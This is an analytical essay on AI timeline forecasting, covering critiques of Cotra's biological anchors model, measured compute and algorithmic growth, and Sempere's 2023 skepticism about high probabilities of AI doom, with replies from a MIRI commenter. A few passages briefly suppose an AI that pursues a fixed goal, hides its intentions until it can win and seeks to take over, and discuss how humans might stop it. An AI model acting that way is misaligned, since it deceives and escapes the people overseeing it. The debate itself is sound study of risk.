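A more specific complaint is about Cotra's estimate of how efficient the machine-learning methods of 2020 were. She put them about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one. According to David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*, her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these had little to do with algorithms and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. If the compute requirement halves every two years,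 it falls by about three orders of magnitude in 20 years. An estimate that would have been much the same in 2000 or 2040 can hardly measure where the field stood in 2020, so the charge of restating a prior seems largely fair here.

### Averaging anchors that may be unsound

In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends averaging the anchors. He argues that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's dates. He cannot tell whether this was the method working as intended or good luck.

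One critic drew a deliberately absurd comparison to an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a 10% chance that the return of Christ ends all economic activity and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with advanced technology. These two possibilities also cancel out, but a prime minister who saw them would stop trusting the other 80% of the forecast. The critic thinks Cotra should have realized from a sum dominated by nematodes that her estimation method was no longer grounded in reality.

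Sempere did not object in general to multiplying guesses. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. Averaging also helps when several methods measure the same quantity with independent errors. But Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about what determines the compute requirement, so averaging them helps only if at least one is roughly right.

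This explains well what averaging cannot do, but the comparison with the economist is unfair to the evolution anchor. Cotra can defend the anchor as an upper bound even if worms have no bearing on how people will build AI, though it is harder to defend as one of six candidates for the actual answer.

### What the forecast got wrong

Astral Codex Ten attributes the report's late dates to unexpectedly fast growth in effective compute, using a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold growth a year. Measured growth was 10.7-fold a year, combining a 3.6-fold increase in computation with a 3.0-fold gain from better algorithms. Over five years, the measured rate compounds to about five orders of magnitude, instead of just under three.

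Most of the error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by 200%. Her main source found that the computation needed to match an early image classifier had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years for most anchors, because progress on a narrow benchmark might exaggerate progress on a transformative task. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment, which made her estimate less accurate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for treating the rates of improvement in prices and algorithms as single fixed values. The model used a very wide range for the computation required but no range for algorithmic progress, the input that turned out to be most wrong.

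The blogger Nostalgebraist had called the model a wrapper for the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Alexander thinks this was wrong about chips but right that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. A commenter on the retrospective argued, less charitably, that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had got algorithms right, some other input would have changed to keep the date respectable. The commenter noted that when she brought her median forward to 2040 in 2022, she attributed this largely to thinking and conversation, and that opinion around her had moved the same way. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed. Cotra also cites a second, from 2013, which she chose not to examine in detail, but neither study would have given her a rate as fast as the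 real one.

Alexander's explanation also leaves out a change in the estimated training requirement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Tom Davidson kept Cotra's training requirements, added a model of growing research spending and got a median of 2043. Crox's update of Davidson's model, which Alexander cites for a date of 2030, raised the growth rates and lowered the requirement. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and inferred that full automation would take 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP rather than 10^36. Faster growth alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032.

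So the compute requirement did matter. In 2020, when there was little other evidence, biology provided a wide range of estimates for it. Later observations of what AI systems could do narrowed that range.

### Six more orders of magnitude at the new rate

The faster growth also makes Sempere's objection less important. Effective compute takes about 11 years to grow by six orders of magnitude at 3.6-fold a year, but only about six years at 10.7-fold. If it grew at the higher rate without interruption from the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020, it would pass 10^41 FLOP in about 2037 and 10^47 in about 2043.

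If the six extra orders of magnitude all come from the environment and simulation methods don't improve, better learning algorithms don't help and only growth in raw computation reduces the delay. Raw computation also grows 3.6-fold a year, so the delay is again 11 years.

Growth in computation may also slow down. Crox thought it could continue at its recent pace only until about 2030, after which each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Once computation grows only as fast as the economy, as eventually happens in Cotra's model, one order of magnitude takes 78 years at 3% a year, and six take more than 450. The same correction can therefore delay one forecaster's date by six years and another's by several centuries.

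The rate of algorithmic progress is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, by tracking the least computation any model had needed to reach a given level of ability. If even the lower rate held for the most advanced models, six orders of magnitude would take about five years.

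Cotra now forecasts from other evidence. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she expected AI to outperform the best human experts at any remote computer work "probably in the early 2030s". In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026), she starts from the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January she had guessed that this length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February was already at about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100. She put the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 at about 10%, and wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out.

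## Sempere's 2023 essay on confident predictions of AI doom

Five months after his post on the evolution anchor, Sempere published *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). The essay explains why confident predictions of AI doom, such as an 80% chance by 2070, made him uneasy. "Doom" is informal for an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent loss. He had recently met someone who put the chance at 96% by 2070.

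Sempere put the chance of advanced power-seeking AI becoming possible and affordable to build by 2070 at about 40%, and the chance of doom at about 10%. If the 10% estimate also runs to 2070 and doom requires such systems, he gave doom about a one in four chance once somebody could build them. Anyone who thinks doom by 2070 is 80% likely must be at least 80% sure that the systems will be feasible by then, which is twice his figure. He thought the difference mattered little in practice, though it made him keener on measures such as bunkers, which would help in many kinds of catastrophe.

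Sempere admitted several weaknesses in the essay. Putting a gut feeling into words can mean inventing reasons for it, and he wanted to give the feeling some weight even if the reasons failed. He mixed controversial points with obvious ones. He was also largely reacting to a worldview he had absorbed, imperfectly, between 2016 and 2019 from people around MIRI and the forum LessWrong. He allowed that perhaps nobody still held it. The essay is therefore a poor guide to what AI safety researchers believed in 2023, but its arguments can be judged separately.

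Most of the detailed replies came from a commenter who worked in research communications at MIRI and thought the risk extremely high.

### How many things have to go wrong

Sempere first asked whether doom is "conjunctive", meaning several things must all happen, or "disjunctive", meaning any one of many failures is enough. He leaned towards conjunctive. For instance, he thought that an AI causing a great catastrophe and that catastrophe then killing everyone were two steps that need separate probabilities.

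The probability of doom depends heavily on whether doom or survival requires several things to happen. If doom requires six steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.8^6, or 26%. If survival requires six such steps instead, the probability of doom is 74%.

Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk of AI doom by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of conditions, a method that tends to produce low numbers. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that the method is biased, and listed things that must go right for humanity to survive. Sempere thought a low result could mean either that the method is biased or that doom really does require many conditions to hold, and he wanted to put some probability on each. He felt social pressure to accept that Soares had settled the matter.

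The MIRI commenter agreed that nobody should feel such pressure. They thought Soares's arguments were good, but that "debunked" was too strong a word and that people should look at the structure of the problem before deciding whether it is conjunctive. A critic in the same discussion complained that Soares mostly states his requirements without arguing for them. One requirement is that governments must not get in the way of a group that could save the world. Soares cited the American response to COVID, but the critic expected the defence department to handle AI and thought it much more competent.

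Another reader pointed out that humans have many ways to stop an AI, even one that has many ways to take over. Some obstacles, such as people cutting the power or the AI lacking access to a laboratory, could defeat a large share of its plans at once. Its chance of success would then grow much more slowly than the number of plans. This seems right, and it means that a long list of possible disasters is weak support for 80% unless somebody estimates how much their points of failure overlap.

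### Concepts that predate deep learning

The arguments Sempere had absorbed mostly predated the success of deep learning, in which developers train large neural networks on data. He thought they were about something like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner, or a much more powerful version of Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules. Such a system might pursue a fixed goal, try to control the world and hide its intentions until it could win. Thinking about it is a good way to come up with possible failures, but he doubted that it shows which will happen. He wasn't sure which worries carried over to deep learning, so he lowered his probability somewhat.

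Sempere drew a comparison with the land value tax. In theory the tax distorts no decisions, because the supply of land is fixed and an owner's actions don't affect the value of the site. But somebody has to measure that value, and the measurement can introduce the inefficiency that the theory ruled out. The reasoning looks sound until someone examines how its concepts apply, and he expected this problem to be severe for predictions ten or thirty years ahead.

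The MIRI commenter thought instead that deep learning had raised the risk. In their view, it worked early, leaving less time to learn how to make AI safe. It also worked without researchers gaining much insight into how reasoning works, and it produced systems whose insides are unusually hard to understand or control.

Sempere asked what the increased risk was being compared with. GPT-3 does the kinds of things its training reinforced, which seemed to him much safer than an equally capable program built around a goal that nobody knows how to specify. The commenter replied that GPT-3 is the wrong example because it isn't a general intelligence, and that the fair comparison is between a general intelligence built by deep learning and one built some other way.

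Both points are reasonable. Sempere gives a reason to doubt particular predictions about how an AI would behave, while the commenter worries that developers can't check how it would behave. The opacity of AI systems is a reason to be less confident that AI will be safe, but it isn't enough on its own to justify 80% confidence that it will be unsafe.

### Whether the danger comes all at once

Sempere accepted that an arbitrarily intelligent system would be very dangerous, but doubted that this tells us much about systems in the near future. Dangers that would be fatal from such a system may first appear in weaker forms, and a model that correctly predicts when human-level AI will arrive doesn't necessarily predict when the extreme dangers will. He also thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, might arrive without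 overwhelming people's ability to adapt, since people adapted to the industrial revolution even though it transformed the world.

The MIRI commenter saw no reason to expect AGI to resemble the industrial revolution, since steam engines don't do science. They expected AI scientists to overtake human ones abruptly, much as Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the world's strongest players within a year. A few years of roughly human-level AI would not reassure them unless someone could explain how people would use that time to make later systems safe. One reader suggested a worldwide moratorium, citing earlier restraint over recombinant DNA.

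The commenter had also argued that extremely novel software rarely works the first time, which makes dire forecasts easy to reach. Someone objected that by this reasoning PowerPoint should kill everyone. The commenter replied that they were also assuming general intelligence is very powerful and isn't friendly by default. Another participant identified a further assumption, a sudden jump in ability just before AGI, and noted that AI safety researchers dispute it far more than the rest. If abilities grow gradually, developers can make some of their mistakes on systems too weak to be fatal. So the disagreement about 80% depends a good deal on this assumption, and Sempere's doubts about the limit are strongest if it is false.

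### Who looks for the arguments against

Sempere put particular weight on selection effects. He argued that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AGI is dangerous, while no community had spent as long looking for arguments that it isn't. His 2022 post had suggested a "meta update" for timelines, and the 2023 essay extended it to predictions of doom.

Sempere quoted a discussion among members of Samotsvety, his forecasting group, about Christian apologists. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so a newcomer who weighs the available arguments will find the defenders better prepared. Similarly, people who think AI risk is nonsense tend to leave the debate. Each sceptic then arrives with one or two objections and meets a community that has answers ready, even if the sceptics' objections would be stronger once developed and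 combined. The members also acknowledged that defenders of evolution out-argue creationists, so a one-sided debate doesn't show that the winning side is wrong.

The MIRI commenter thought the effect was minor for a question people had argued about for decades. Ten times as much effort on one side matters a great deal when people are looking for the tenth argument, but much less by the thousandth. If there are 20 equally good arguments on each side, the better-staffed side might early on have found ten and the other side one. Later the count might be 19 to 15, and a reader could judge the question fairly well from the arguments available.

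Sempere answered that MIRI paid the commenter to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to say that MIRI was wrong. The commenter pointed to a list they had published in 2018 of reasons to worry less. A third participant was unimpressed by one such post, given everything else MIRI had written. The commenter objected that people who believe the risk is high could never meet this standard, because they will naturally write more about the reasons for their belief. Sempere said he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding evidence. He argued that medieval theologians produced many proofs of God without conspiring, and that the problem can arise in a group whose members are all sincere.

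The commenter then described the incentives in more detail. MIRI set out to build AGI quickly, but dropped that aim after its founder examined his assumption that AGI would turn out well. Its first big donor, Peter Thiel, liked its optimism and stopped giving within a few years, once he found it too gloomy. Machine-learning researchers, a much larger group, have financial and social reasons to say that their work is safe. The commenter concluded that intellectuals overall probably leaned against belief in AI risk.

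This history is good evidence that MIRI did not adopt its view for money. It does less to answer Sempere's worry about how much careful work each side had done. The commenter had conceded that sceptics' efforts were shallower, more like what people come up with to win a casual argument than what they find by working on a question full time. The debate's age is also less reassuring if deep learning changed its subject, because people had then spent much less time looking for arguments about the new systems. Sempere's discount seems justified for speculative arguments, which are hard to check. He said that experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still move him.

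### Social pressure

People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to see AI as more dangerous. Sempere suspected that leaders there treat belief in short timelines and high risk as a sign of being rational, which rewards people for being persuaded. Isolating people from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to unusual beliefs, whether or not they are true.

Sempere's skepticism came partly from experience. He had taken part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that was connected until 2019 with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning. He quoted a co-founder who had left CFAR and accused it of luring participants into fear of AI while claiming to teach them to think better. An ESPR instructor told him that the camp had separated from CFAR and tried to correct such problems. Sempere lowered his trust in arguments from these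 circles, but called this a personal update that he did not expect others to share.

The MIRI commenter had heard conflicting accounts of CFAR and found this one plausible in part, though neither of the two workshops they had attended seemed dishonest. They also thought that society at large exerts more pressure in the other direction, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. They had needed time and sympathetic company to think about it seriously. Newcomers to the Bay Area might change their minds because they are manipulated or because they find that time and company, so the change alone is weak evidence both of manipulation and of good arguments. The number of local converts therefore shouldn't count in favour of high estimates.

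### From a model's probability to one's own

Sempere distinguished the probability a model gives from the probability a person should hold after considering everything, including the chance that the model is wrong. For example, he might enter his own estimates into Cotra's timelines model and get a probability, but he would then add further uncertainty. His weak impression was that the most confident people skip this step.

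He suggested that Samotsvety ask what a model predicts, whether it is roughly correct, and how likely doom is if it isn't. As a formula, this is

P = t·p + (1 − t)·q

where p is the model's probability of doom, t is the probability that the model is roughly right, and q is the probability of doom if it is wrong. For a model that gives p = 80%, the results are:

| Trust in the model (t) | P if q = 5% | P if q = 30% |
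| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 72.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 55% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 7% | about 10% | about 34% |

If q is 5%, 50% trust in the model lowers 80% to 42.5%, and staying at 70% or more requires at least 87% trust. To reach Sempere's 10%, trust has to fall to about 7%, which is close to rejecting the model altogether. Doubts about selection effects and social pressure hardly justify that. More probably, his own reasoning about the steps to doom gives far less than 80% to begin with. A model that gives 15%, with 50% trust and the same q, would produce exactly 10%.

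The second column shows how much depends on q. Finding a fault in an argument that AI is dangerous doesn't show that AI is safe, and Sempere himself worried that AI might prove dangerous in a form nobody had expected. In the discussion of *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, a post sharing the essay on another forum, he said that the specifics of how the risk would develop were still open. That is a reason to trust each detailed scenario less, but also not to set q very low.

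The adjustment to Cotra's timelines can also go either way. She reserved 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low, which only covers AI arriving later than they predict, but her largest known error made her dates too late.

### Why so many people say 5%

An employee of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, agreed with much of the essay but doubted that it should change estimates near 5%. They had found the arguments of worried experts persuasive, which led them to a fairly high probability, and had then lowered it because of concerns like Sempere's. Applying the essay to their 5% would therefore count the same doubts twice. They added that experts who expect this discount have an incentive to exaggerate to offset it. Another participant did not see that happening.

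Someone else suspected that people say 5% when they mean "can't rule it out". They expected estimates to vary by many orders of magnitude, as the factors involved do, yet hardly anyone says 0.1% or 0.001%.

Even if q is zero in the formula, a person can reach 0.1% only by assigning a probability of less than 1 in 800 to a model that predicts 80%. Few people can justify such confidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Wide uncertainty about the inputs therefore tends to rule out extremely low estimates as well as extremely high ones. Estimates of 2% or 15% would be about as easy to defend as 5%.

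### The hurdles of forecasting AI

In January, Sempere had also doubted that anyone could accurately predict events decades away. That November, he developed the point in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, arguing that good short-term forecasters may have learned the wrong habits for long-term questions. They get little feedback on predictions that take decades to resolve, and the rule that things change more slowly than people expect may fail over longer periods.

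Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, and in that case a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%.

Definitions are another problem. Misha Yagudin, who had reviewed the evolution-anchor post and contributed to the 2023 essay, knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Even "FLOP per dollar", which the biological anchors report relies on, is ambiguous. The number of FLOP depends on the numerical precision of the operations and on whether a multiplication combined with an addition counts as one operation or two. The dollar amount is unclear when a chip maker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips. These ambiguities can change the answer to a narrow forecasting question, though they hardly matter for the anchors.

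Questions about doom also resolve too late for anyone to be rewarded for a correct answer. And most AI forecasts aren't tied to a decision, unlike an estimate of a start-up's chance of failure for someone deciding whether to found it.

He worried most that updating on evidence works only if the truth is among the hypotheses considered. He suspected that for AI it often isn't, and pointed out that most observers, including MIRI, had failed to foresee large language models. He still thought forecasting did reasonably well compared with alternatives such as scenario planning, which might assume even more about how events will unfold. The evidence on long-range prediction was mixed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for predictions five years ahead, but a later study found that experts did fairly well at predicting some slowly changing political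 variables 25 years ahead.

### Whether surprises mostly delay AI

In the January essay, Sempere also argued that unknown unknowns "mostly delay AGI", because pandemics, nuclear war and other shocks could disrupt supply chains. People can now begin to check this claim. He accepted that some surprises would speed up AGI, and added that the higher a person's probability, the more unknown unknowns should move it towards 50%. Applied generally, that rule would also raise probabilities below 50%, including his own 40% for feasible power-seeking AI.

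Recent AI progress has mostly exceeded forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, but he still underestimated it. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated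 solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This partly supports Sempere's view that impressive AI may change the world more slowly than its abilities suggest.

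Todd attributes much of his error to not knowing whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He had placed his forecasts about halfway between that trend and the older one, and the faster one continued. Sempere's later warning about forecasters who have learned to expect little change fits this error better than his January claim about delays does.

Forecasts have also moved later at times. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, three of the people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* drifted towards FutureSearch's slower forecast during 2025, and two of them moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers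 than stop using it.

Eighteen months is too short to refute a claim about unknown unknowns, particularly the rare disasters Sempere had in mind. His 2% example implies that most periods of that length will pass without a nuclear war or another pandemic, which makes people who ignored such risks look better than they should. But the record does count against his claim that surprises would "mostly" slow AI down. He named only shocks that would do so, and the surprises that occurred included a lasting acceleration.

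Some experts now expect much faster progress than Sempere did in 2023. They think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, as Croxton reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). If they are even roughly right, a 40% probability of advanced power-seeking AI becoming feasible by 2070 was much too low.

Raising that 40% to near certainty would increase the total chance of doom in his 2023 figures from 10% to about 25%, still far below 80%, if the chance of doom once such systems are feasible stays at one in four. A higher total would require a separate argument that AI arriving this soon is more likely to be fatal, for example because researchers have less time to learn how to control it.
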